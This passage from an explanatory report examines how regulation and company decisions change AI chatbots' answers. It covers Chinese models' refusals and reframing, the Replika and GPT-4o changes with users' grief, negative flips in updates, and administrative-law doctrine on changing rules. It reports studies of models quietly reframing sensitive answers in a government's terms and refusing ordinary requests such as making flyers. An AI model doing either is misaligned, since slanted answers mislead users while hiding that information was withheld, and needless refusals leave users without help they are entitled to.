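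The other explanation is the text models learn from. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in a large public training dataset. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The resulting model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on closed commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's 84 percent.

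A government that controls its country's newspapers can thus influence foreign models without giving their developers any orders. This influence could also explain why the Mistral and Meta models in the Qwen audit reframed more in Chinese. It explains the refusals in the Oversight Board's test less convincingly, because a model trained on propaganda learns what to say about Xi Jinping but sees few examples of declining to make a flyer.

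### What caused the changes?

China's required values didn't change between December 2024 and May 2025, so they can't by themselves explain why DeepSeek's models became more evasive over that period. Enforcement is a more plausible explanation. The authorities issued the final version of the national standard on April 25, 2025. That same month, according to sources cited by Yang and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration announced a campaign against the abuse of AI technology. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on May 28.

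The timing suggests a link, but not for all of the decline. The fall from 52 to 30 percent had already happened by January, and V3-0324 also became more evasive before April. The standard's list of risks was more than a year old by April.

The China Media Project suggests a different cause, DeepSeek's sudden fame. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in mid-February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for public services. In the China Media Project's view, success brought closer government involvement, as it had for earlier Chinese internet companies. It notes that the international version of Manus, an AI agent from a company based in China, freely discussed Tiananmen, and attributes this to Manus's smaller success. Manus's foreign audience would explain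 it equally well. The argument about DeepSeek is plausible, but it is inferred from timing and rests on no published order to change the model. DeepSeek might have tightened its restrictions to please government customers without any order.

Qwen versions are hard to compare because they differ in size, Qwen3.5 has a new architecture, and Alibaba doesn't disclose everything it changed in training. Yang and colleagues say their study can't establish regulation as the cause. But they argue that general differences in ability or data are not enough to explain the results, because the gap between Chinese and other models was concentrated on sensitive subjects. On sensitive images, Chinese models reframed 18.4 percent of answers and the other two models 5.9 percent. On politically safe images, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 percent. When GPT-5.5 judged the answers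 instead of Claude, the difference between the sensitive-image gap and the safe-image gap was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. The models also refused 54 percent of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests that only praised it. Earlier research similarly found that censors of Chinese social media were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. A model that had only learned from favourable news coverage of the government would be unlikely to refuse to help its supporters.

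But American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also made a broader comparison, testing whether Chinese models refuse political requests in particular more than American ones do, but that result was fragile too. They estimated a difference of 18 percentage points, but a difference at least that large appeared in 24 percent of the possible ways of assigning the eight models to two groups. The estimated difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

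The Chinese standard may reward reframing because it tests models both for refusing questions they must answer and for producing prohibited content. A model that declines questions about Chinese history may fail the first test, and one that answers them frankly may fail the second, but one that answers in the government's own terms would pass both. This hypothesis would fit the rise in Qwen's reframing. If regulators test mainly in Chinese, it would also fit the tendency of Chinese models to deflect questions in Chinese that they refuse in English.

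There are two reasons to doubt this hypothesis. China's test banks date from February 2024, six months before Alibaba released the oldest of the four Qwen models, so the incentive probably didn't appear partway through the series. Refusals also rose with Qwen3.5, when the hypothesis implies they should have fallen. Researchers could check the hypothesis by comparing subjects on the standard's must-not-refuse list with equally sensitive subjects that aren't on it. If the test matters, refusals should have fallen and reframing should have risen mainly on the listed subjects.

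Stronger evidence of causation would combine a dated order with tests of the same service shortly before and after the order took effect, preferably alongside tests of a similar model it didn't cover. Claims that a regulator outside China changed a chatbot's answers require the same kind of evidence. A single round of testing isn't enough. For instance, the Oversight Board found that Grok 4 Fast refused none of its requests for critical material, but this doesn't show whether an earlier or later Grok behaved differently, or whether any government had intervened. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, at every stage from training to public use. Researchers could then compare the dates of those requests with changes in the answers.

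## What do such changes do to users' trust?

When a chatbot's answers change, users can lose trust in it in at least three ways. They may doubt its accuracy, find that it no longer handles tasks they had come to rely on it for, or miss the character they were used to talking to. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments on a ChatGPT model change, reports all three complaints. One user said the new model sometimes contradicted itself, another called its performance uneven, and a third had cried all morning over a lost bond.

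Trust can mean confidence in a model's accuracy, reliance on it, or attachment to it, and researchers need different evidence for each. To study confidence, they have to compare how much people believe the answers with how often the answers are right. To study reliance, they have to watch what people do with a model before and after an update. Attachment shows up in surveys and in what people write when they lose a model or feature. A survey with only the question "Do you trust this chatbot?" would mix the three together, even though a user could easily miss the old model's warmth and still believe the new one more. The two best-documented cases, Replika and GPT-4o, are mostly about attachment.

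### Replika and the Italian order

Replika is an app, made by the American company Luka, in which users create a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites press tests in which the app gave unsuitable replies to minors and finds that Luka did not check users' ages. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done in response. The order did not require Luka to remove sexual content, and it applied only to users in Italy.

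Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had been romantic partners for years began answering sexual messages with lines such as "let's change the subject".

Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with pressure from investors, Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*. She also said that the filter had been in the works long before the ruling, but The Decoder thought a link seemed obvious, in *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*.

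Luka's letters to the Garante give a different impression. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises one from March 31, 2023, in which Luka listed what it had done in response to the order, including limiting sexual conversations to people who were already active users on February 1.

This doesn't prove that the order caused the removal. Luka had already restored role-play for older users by the time of the letter, so the letter describes a later and narrower restriction. A company that wants a regulator to lift a ban also has good reason to present whatever it has done as compliance. The timing is inconclusive too, because a developer can prepare a filter for months or add one in an afternoon. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe the removal as a response to the order, and Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026),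 in *Disrupted Companionship*, attribute it to regulatory pressure. Neither team set out to test this.

Even if the order was the cause, it was about data and age checks, so it was not strictly a value requirement. When the Garante fined Luka €5 million, its press release *AI* of May 19, 2025 gave similar grounds: no proper legal basis for processing data, an inadequate privacy policy and no age verification. Luka's appeal was pending at the time.

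### How Replika's users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023, and compared the posts from before the removal with those from after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
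| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but people were also posting four times as much, so the negative share of all posts rose from about 25 to 38 percent. That is still a clear change, and De Freitas and colleagues found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023. The software that sorted posts by emotion was fairly imprecise. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

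People who post on a forum are not typical users. Replika had about 2 million users at the time, 250,000 of them paying, and those who hardly noticed the change had little reason to write about it. In a separate survey, 101 Replika users, also recruited on Reddit, rated their companion as closer than a close friend but not as close as a family member.

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, while others read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. On a 100-point scale of mourning, users whose companion had turned cold scored 50.6 without the option to go back and 39.0 with it. Among users who read that nothing had changed, the option raised the score from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made them suspect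 a hidden change.

These results are good evidence that changing a companion's behaviour can cause something like grief. They are weaker evidence about trust, which De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure. The researchers argue that a consistent persona makes trust possible, and the refund requests suggest that some customers no longer thought the product was worth paying for.

Do and colleagues looked for the same reaction across many services. They compiled 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a platform altered or ended an AI companion. Platforms made 15 of these changes for safety or compliance reasons, which include the company's own judgment and app store rules as well as government pressure. For 19 cases, the researchers had enough Reddit data, about 7.1 million posts and comments, to compare the 90 days before a change with the 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health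 and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Users tended to react worse when the change removed what had sustained the relationship and when the platform gave them little help with the transition.

However, Do and colleagues included only cases where users had lost access altogether or where a negative reaction had already been documented. Their average therefore describes changes that upset people and can't show how often changes do so. Distress also doesn't show that a change was wrong. The Garante was worried about children in sexual conversations, and a restriction that protects them may still hurt adults who had done nothing wrong.

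### GPT-4o, without a government order

On August 6 and 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. No government had asked for the change. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and some did both. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of a committed group of protesters and can't show how ChatGPT's users felt in general.

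Lai also tested whether people protested differently when they felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice indirectly or not at all. Posts that described the lost choice in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to make such claims. Expressions of grief didn't follow this pattern. The result depends on about 16 posts, but it suggests that being forced to switch causes anger that is distinct from grief over the old model. A change required by law is also forced on users, who might blame the government, the company or both.

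The dispute continued after GPT-4o came back. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) later sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. About 15 percent were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, slightly more than were about people's experiences with GPT-4o. This is trust in how a company treats its customers, and a user could have no confidence in OpenAI's promises but still believe what ChatGPT writes about tax.

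Luka and OpenAI both calmed their users by restoring the old version. Kuyda announced on March 24, 2023 that anyone who had joined before February 1 could switch back, and wrote that the company had to give people "their partners back exactly the way they were" (quoted in Tong, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*). A developer under a government order may not be allowed to restore an old version.

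In that case it may be kinder to make clear that the old version is gone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion users' forums, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Participants in the experiment on going back really could go back, while the forum users often could only hope to, so the two findings don't conflict. Even users who can go back may not regain confidence in the future. One man who got his Replika back told Tong that he now worried about her becoming "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers".

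### More accurate but less dependable

People who use a chatbot for work learn where it makes mistakes, and check its answers there. An update can make this knowledge wrong even if it improves the model. A negative flip is a question that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Over any set of questions,

$$\text{gain in accuracy}=\frac{\text{newly right}-\text{newly wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

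so a developer who reports only the gain could be hiding a large number of negative flips behind a larger number of improvements.

Suppose that a nurse asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about doses, half about tablets and half about syrups. She has learned that the old version is nearly always right about tablets and often wrong about syrups, so she checks every syrup answer against the leaflet and trusts the rest. The developer then retrains the model (the numbers are invented):

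| Questions | Old version right | New version right | Does she check? | Errors she misses, old | Errors she misses, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on tablets | 495 | 450 | No | 5 | 50 |
| 500 on syrups | 305 | 430 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 880 | | 5 | 50 |

The new version is right 88 percent of the time instead of 80, but ten times as many errors get past the nurse. At least 45 of the tablet questions must be negative flips, because correct answers fell from 495 to 450. If she knew about the change, she could start checking tablets too, so the harm depends on how long it takes her to find out.

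A similar but much smaller effect appeared in the eBay team's content moderation experiment. Fine-tuning made Llama's decisions on hate speech more accurate overall, but the model correctly removed two fewer posts than before, so at least two decisions were negative flips, changing from right to wrong. A moderator who relied on the model for those removals would have been slightly worse off after fine-tuning.

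Flips are harder to count when a rule is reversed. After the medicines regulator replaces its ban with the leaflet rule, an old refusal to state a dose is no longer the correct answer, so an update that replaces the refusal does not cause a negative flip. But a clinic might have let patients use the chatbot because it never gave doses. To know whom an update will affect, a developer should therefore also count the answers that had to change under the new rule.

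Users may also notice changes that nobody announced. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, reports that 22 percent of the discussions about models described a personality drifting even though the version stayed the same. The company may have changed a system prompt or a filter. Or nothing may have changed, since chatbots vary their wording from one answer to the next.

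De Freitas and colleagues used another imagined update to test how 302 users of companion apps would react to an improvement. Those who read that their companion now understood language much better agreed that it was more capable (83 points out of 100). They also felt more strongly that it was no longer the same companion (45.7 points, compared with 18.4 when nothing had changed) and mourned slightly more.

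This experiment is about attachment, and its participants didn't have to use the updated model. To measure reliance, researchers would have to let people work with a model until they knew its weaknesses, then update it and count how many of its errors those people missed. Comparing them with a second group who had only used the new version would show how many errors they missed because of old habits.

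### What a user can notice

When a chatbot refuses to say how many people died in a disaster, the user can tell that something is missing and look elsewhere. If it instead gives a smooth account of the rescue effort that leaves out the disputed figure, the user may be satisfied with the answer. Yang and colleagues argue that such reframing is more harmful than refusal because it removes the signal people rely on to recognise that a model has withheld information. They also cite misinformation research suggesting that people find distortions especially hard to detect in confident answers.

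If they are right, surveys of trust could be misleading. In the Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested, refusals became rarer overall while reframing became much more common. Users of the newer models might well report more confidence because they get fewer refusals and longer answers, even though the answers on these subjects would be less trustworthy.

Yang and colleagues studied what models write, not how people react, so claims about users' trust remain arguments. Some users would notice the slant, particularly those who know the subject or ask the same question in two languages. Refusals can also damage trust, because someone who can't get a chatbot to discuss a history exam may conclude that it is useless for history in general, even if only a few topics are restricted.

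Users can't tell from a refusal who decided on the restriction. Replika's users could see that their companions were turning them down, but they didn't know why or how long this would last.

### Telling users that the law requires it

A chatbot could add a notice such as "the law in your country does not allow me to answer this". This might raise trust in the company, because the notice is honest about the government's responsibility for the refusal. But it might also lower trust in the chatbot, because users would wonder what else the government had changed. The effect probably depends on what users think of the government.

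Two experiments come close to this question. In one by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt the loss less when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end than when it ended suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. In the other, by De Freitas and colleagues, people who could go back to an old version identical to the new one mourned more than those who heard nothing about going back. A message about change can thus reassure people about a real change, but it can also unsettle them when nothing has changed. Neither experiment mentioned a law or measured whether people believed the AI's answers.

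A direct test would give people the same restricted answer with no explanation, with a reference to company policy, or with a reference to the law. It should separately measure their trust in that answer, in the chatbot's answers on unrelated subjects, in the company, and in the government. Anyone drafting a duty to notify users would need all of these measurements, because a drop in trust isn't always bad. A notice is useful if it makes people check a restricted answer elsewhere, but harmful if it makes them stop believing the chatbot on an unrelated subject such as paracetamol.

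### Losing trust by staying the same

Users can lose trust in a model that never changes as well as in one that does. For example, a hospital might help rank patients for kidney transplants with a model trained when the rules gave lower priority to people who used to drink heavily. If the country then dropped that rule as unfair, a patient who discovered that the model still applied it would probably lose trust in it.

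People's own moral judgments also change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as their years on the waiting list, their number of dependents and how much they used to drink. The main results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice.

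On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Simple AI models trained on their answers had error rates 5 to 16 percent higher for people who changed their minds a lot than for stable participants. Predictions for the less stable group also got worse over time. A model trained once on people's preferences can therefore go out of date, which supports the case for updating it.

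The same results are also a reason not to follow every shift. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a new view after reflection, from noise caused by tiredness or wandering attention. Some participants had come to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer who retrained on each new set of answers would train the model on some of that noise.

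A legislature that debates a rule for a year filters out much of the noise in public opinion, so its decision is a better reason to retrain a model than a shift in a survey. A decree may have had much less scrutiny, and the next government can quickly reverse it, as happened in the United States with efforts to prevent discrimination. Many Americans would have called the old policy legitimate and the new one a mistake, and many others would have said the opposite, so a model that followed each policy while it was in force would have disappointed one group and then the other.

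Keswani and colleagues didn't ask whether people's trust in an AI changed, so their study supports the premise that preferences change, but not the conclusion that people lose trust in a model that doesn't keep up. That conclusion is most plausible when users know about the new rule and need what it allows. For example, a parent who needs help and has read that the regulator ended its ban has good reason to stop asking the model if it still refuses.

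## What does administrative law ask of a government that changes its rules?

Users of Replika and ChatGPT complained that a company had changed, without warning, something they had built their habits around. People have made the same complaint about governments for much longer. Courts answer it mostly through administrative law, which governs how ministries, agencies and other public bodies use their powers.

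Suppose a café owner spends €8,000 on gas heaters for the terrace because the city allows them. A new council then bans gas heaters to reduce pollution. The ban may well be a good rule, but if it takes effect tomorrow, the owner loses most of the €8,000 despite having done nothing wrong. If the council announces the ban two winters ahead, the owner can get some use out of the heaters first. If the council fines the owner for using them last winter, when they were legal, the owner could not have avoided the fine by carefully following the law.

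The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a system of rules must stay reasonably constant to count as law, because people can't guide their actions by rules that change too often. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he tells the story of a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight different ways, one of which is amending a good code so often that his subjects can't keep up. But Fuller thought that, of his requirements for law, constancy was the least suited to a constitutional limit, since nobody could sensibly fix how often a law may change. Courts seldom try to set such a limit, and usually look instead at how a government made a particular change and what it had led people to expect.

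### Notice and comment

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, now part of the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees*, sets the basic procedure for making regulations, which lawyers call notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, citing its legal authority and giving either the proposed text or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it has also had to post a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Anyone interested can submit facts or arguments, and the agency has to consider them and publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. It must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

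The exceptions cover a lot of what agencies do. The procedure doesn't apply to military and foreign affairs, or to matters relating to public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. The exception for contracts helps explain how agencies could add AI principles to their purchases without first proposing a regulation. A separate procurement statute partly fills this gap by generally requiring agencies to publish for comment any purchasing policies that significantly affect contractors. They must do this 60 days before the policies take effect, unless circumstances are urgent and compelling.

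Agencies can also skip notice and comment for guidance, which includes interpretive rules (the agency's view of what existing law means) and general statements of policy. They can skip it for any rule if they find "good cause", meaning the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The 30-day wait has similar exceptions, plus one for rules that lift a restriction, since people rarely need time to prepare for those.

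In 2006 the Department of Labor issued guidance that mortgage lenders' loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed that guidance, without asking for comments either time. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was lawful, because an agency that doesn't need notice and comment to issue an interpretation doesn't need it to change one. The lenders argued that such reversals were unfair to companies that had relied on the earlier view, but the Court pointed to other protections, including the duty to give reasons for a change.

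Formal regulations are harder to undo. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) that an agency must go through notice and comment to repeal one, even when a new president has different priorities. Some presidents have begun their terms with a moratorium on new regulations, and agencies have often cited the good-cause exception to justify carrying it out. In April 2025 Donald Trump went further and directed agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations they considered clearly unlawful.

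### Fair notice before a penalty

A government can also surprise people by reinterpreting a rule that remains in force. The best-known recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012), which concerned the US ban on indecent broadcasting. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had long been lenient about isolated swear words. In its 2001 guidelines, it said that one important factor in judging indecency was whether a programme dwelt on or repeated the offensive material.

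The singer Cher swore during a live awards show on Fox in 2002, and the television personality Nicole Richie did the same a year later. An ABC drama showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004, after all three broadcasts, the FCC ruled on a remark by the singer Bono at the Golden Globes and said for the first time that a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to the earlier programmes. It didn't fine Fox, but it fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, more than $1.2 million in all.

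The Court ruled for the broadcasters. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires that people be able to find out what the law forbids before the government punishes them for it, and that rules be precise enough to keep officials from enforcing them arbitrarily. The Court applies these requirements especially strictly to speech, because people unsure of the limits may not say things they are legally free to say.

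The government argued that Fox had suffered no penalty. But the FCC had the power to count the finding against Fox if it broke the rules again, and the finding could also hurt Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. The Court would not make Fox depend on the FCC's promise not to use that power. In ABC's case, the government cited a 1960 decision suggesting that televised nudity might be illegal. That one old remark was too little to support a fine of over a million dollars, particularly since the FCC had let other brief nudity pass.

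The Court did not decide whether the FCC's new policy was too vague for future broadcasts or violated the First Amendment, and it told the FCC it could change the policy again. Fair notice therefore protected the broadcasters from punishment for programmes they had already aired, but it did not give them a right to keep airing expletives.

### Reasons for changing course

Three years earlier, a dispute over the same swear words had led to the leading American decision on how well an agency must explain a change, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An appeals court had found the FCC's new policy arbitrary because the FCC had not shown why its original reasons for leniency no longer held.

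The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. It found nothing in the statute that makes a revised policy harder to defend than a first one. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, that the statute permits the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it. It need not convince judges that these reasons are better than the old ones. The FCC had openly rejected its earlier rulings. It had also argued that exempting single expletives would lead to more of them, and that broadcasters could now bleep out a word more easily. The Court found these reasons sufficient, even without studies of how swearing on television affects children.

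The Court said an agency has to explain more when its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when the old policy has created "serious reliance interests", meaning that people have made important commitments because of it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, would have required more of every agency that changes policy, including an explanation of why it changed.

Reliance was the deciding issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Car dealerships employ service advisors, who meet customers and sell them repairs. In 1970 the Department of Labor said these employees were entitled to overtime pay. It reversed that position in 1978, after courts had disagreed with it, and confirmed the new position in its handbook in 1987. In 2008 it proposed to write the new position into its regulations, but its final rule in 2011 gave service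 advisors overtime again.

Dealerships had arranged their pay around the exemption for more than thirty years, and the new rule exposed them to claims for unpaid overtime. The Department mentioned their objections but gave almost no reason for the reversal beyond calling its reading of the statute reasonable. The Court held that such a brief explanation might be enough in other cases, but not after decades of reliance, so judges could not defer to the rule. It sent the case back without deciding whether service advisors were exempt. Two years later it interpreted the statute itself and decided that they were.

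In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the penalty in *Encino* matters less today, but agencies must still explain a change. That duty was central to *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, or DACA. Since 2012 this programme had let some 700,000 people who had come to the United States illegally as children apply for renewable two-year protection from deportation, with permission to work. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful. The acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it the next day, although people whose permits expired within six months could renew once more.

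Everyone in the case agreed that the Department could end DACA, but the Court found that Duke had gone about it wrongly in two ways. First, she ended the protection from deportation without considering whether to keep it, even though the Attorney General's legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits. The Court compared this with a 1983 case in which regulators had concluded that automatic seat belts would not work well. They dropped a requirement to fit cars with either those belts or airbags, without considering whether to require airbags alone.

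Duke had also ignored people's reliance on DACA. Recipients had started degrees, careers and businesses, bought homes and had children. The government replied that nobody could rely on a programme that was granted in two-year periods and expressly conferred no rights. The Court said those limits could weaken a claim of reliance but did not automatically defeat it, and the Department had to weigh that reliance itself. It could have considered longer renewals, or later end dates for people who were finishing a degree, military service or medical treatment, though the Court did not require it to adopt any of these. The Court also did not decide whether DACA was lawful or wise, and the Department remained free to try again to end the programme.

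Only some expectations count as reliance. In 2025 makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had described one standard in its guidance and applied another to their applications. SCOTUSblog reported that the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this complaint in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The Court found the FDA's refusals consistent enough with its guidance. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights Justice Samuel Alito's statement in the case that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. By this logic, a café owner who kept using banned heaters because inspectors never came could not object when inspections began.

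This line isn't obvious. The Labor Department's handbook was partly a statement about how officials would enforce the law. But the car dealers could look to an official position the Department had held since 1978, so they didn't have to guess what inspectors would do.

### Changing the rules for the past

The café owner's worst case was a fine for last winter. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), American agencies generally can't adopt regulations that apply retroactively. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, repaid hospitals for their costs up to a limit that depended partly on local wages. In 1981 the Secretary of Health and Human Services changed how those wages were calculated without first asking for public comments. A court struck down the change in 1983, and the Secretary paid the hospitals under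 the old method.

In 1984 the Secretary adopted the same change again, after taking comments, and applied it to the fifteen months from July 1981. Seven hospitals had to return more than $2 million. All the justices agreed that applying the change retroactively was unlawful. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Court will not read a general power to make rules as a power to make retroactive ones unless Congress says so expressly. The Secretary argued that the hospitals had known about the change since 1981, and that a rule struck down over a procedural fault deserved special treatment. The Court did not decide whether this argument might work in other contexts, because the Medicare statute ruled out retroactive cost limits.

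Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result and added a distinction that lawyers still use. A rule is retroactive in the strict sense if it changes the legal consequences of past actions. The Medicare rule did this because it changed what the government owed for costs that hospitals had already incurred. A rule that applies only to the future can still make past decisions less valuable. Scalia called this "secondary" retroactivity and gave the example of a tax on the future income of trusts set up when such income was tax-free. Likewise, the Secretary could have applied the new wage formula to future costs, even if hospitals had relied on the old one when they signed long labour contracts.

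Agencies may generally adopt rules of the second kind. But Scalia thought that such a rule might be arbitrary if it made a large past investment worthless. A ban on gas heaters that takes effect tomorrow raises this issue, although a court would probably want to see a bigger loss than €8,000.

The *Bowen* decision concerns only regulations. When an agency decides an individual case, it can state a new principle and apply it to past conduct, much as a court does. The FCC did this when it ruled on the Cher and Nicole Richie broadcasts. The broadcasters therefore could not win just because the policy was newer than the programmes, and had to rely on the constitutional doctrine of fair notice.

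### Promises and settled practice in English law

English courts can protect a person's reliance on a public body's promise or settled practice, which they call a legitimate expectation. Some expectations are procedural, such as being consulted before a change. Others are substantive, meaning that the person expects the benefit itself.

The procedural kind was at issue in *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in November 1984. Lawyers call it the GCHQ case, after the government's electronic intelligence agency. GCHQ staff had belonged to national trade unions since 1947, and managers normally consulted them about important changes to working conditions. Between 1979 and 1981, strikes and other industrial action disrupted the agency's work. At the end of 1983 Margaret Thatcher, as the minister responsible,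 barred the staff from national unions without consulting anyone.

The Lords held that an expectation can arise from an express promise or from a regular practice that people can reasonably expect to continue. The unions would therefore normally have had a right to consultation. They lost because the government showed that it had feared that consulting them would cause further disruption, and the judges accepted that national security outweighed fairness. The expectation covered only consultation, so the judges did not hold that staff had a right to stay in their unions, and they expressed no view on whether the ban was a good idea.

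Pamela Coughlan's case more firmly established the substantive kind of legitimate expectation. Coughlan was severely disabled after a road accident in 1971 and needed long-term care. In 1993 she and seven other patients agreed to move from an old hospital to Mardon House, a new facility in Devon, because the health authority had promised that they could stay "for as long as they chose" (Clayton, 2003, *Legitimate Expectations, Policy, and the Principle of Consistency*). Five years later the health authority found Mardon House too expensive and decided, after a public consultation, to close it. The residents would move into local authority care, where they might face means-tested charges (Casemine, *Coughlan & Ors v. North & East Devon Health Authority*).

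The health authority had already consulted people, so more consultation would not have solved the problem. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1999 (officially reported in 2001) that a court can protect the promised benefit itself. The court asks whether breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would amount to an abuse of power, and weighs fairness to the individual against any overriding reason for the change. According to the Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the authority had neither taken full account of the promise nor shown that a public interest overrode it.

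This claim was unusually strong because the authority had made a clear promise to a handful of people about something as important as their home, and keeping it would cost money but would not upset a national policy. *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, presents the case as a striking illustration of the unequal power between citizen and state. A stronger public interest, or an offer of equivalent accommodation, might have justified closing Mardon House, as the court did not decide that it had to stay open forever.

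Settled practice can have a similar effect without any promise. For over twenty years, Britain's tax authority accepted tax relief claims that Unilever filed after the legal deadline. Then it enforced the deadline and rejected claims worth millions of pounds. In *Regina v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte Unilever plc*, the Court of Appeal called this an abuse of power because the authority had given no "clear and general advance notice". The judges stressed how unusual the facts were. They didn't give Unilever a permanent right to file late, and the authority could have enforced the deadline in later years with notice.

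### The European Union's prudent trader

EU law also protects legitimate expectations, and many of the leading cases are about farming, where the rules used to change often. In 1979 a Dutch farmer named Mulder took money under a European scheme to reduce milk surpluses and agreed to deliver no milk for five years. While the farm was out of production, the European Community introduced milk quotas based on recent deliveries. Mulder had none, so the Dutch authorities refused the farm a quota. The Court of Justice held in 1988 that farmers in this position couldn't expect to return to an unchanged market, but could expect the Community not to exclude them from the market for having accepted its offer.

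Claims of this kind usually fail unless an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances or, as with Mulder, encouraged a specific commitment. A company can't rely on the continuation of an arrangement that the institutions have discretion to alter, and it can't complain about a change that a prudent and well-informed trader would have foreseen. In 1987 margarine makers lost a claim over cheap butter that the Commission had sold from its stores around Christmas. They had hoped that the Commission would not repeat earlier sales, partly because it had admitted that these did not work very well, but the Court didn't regard that admission as a promise.

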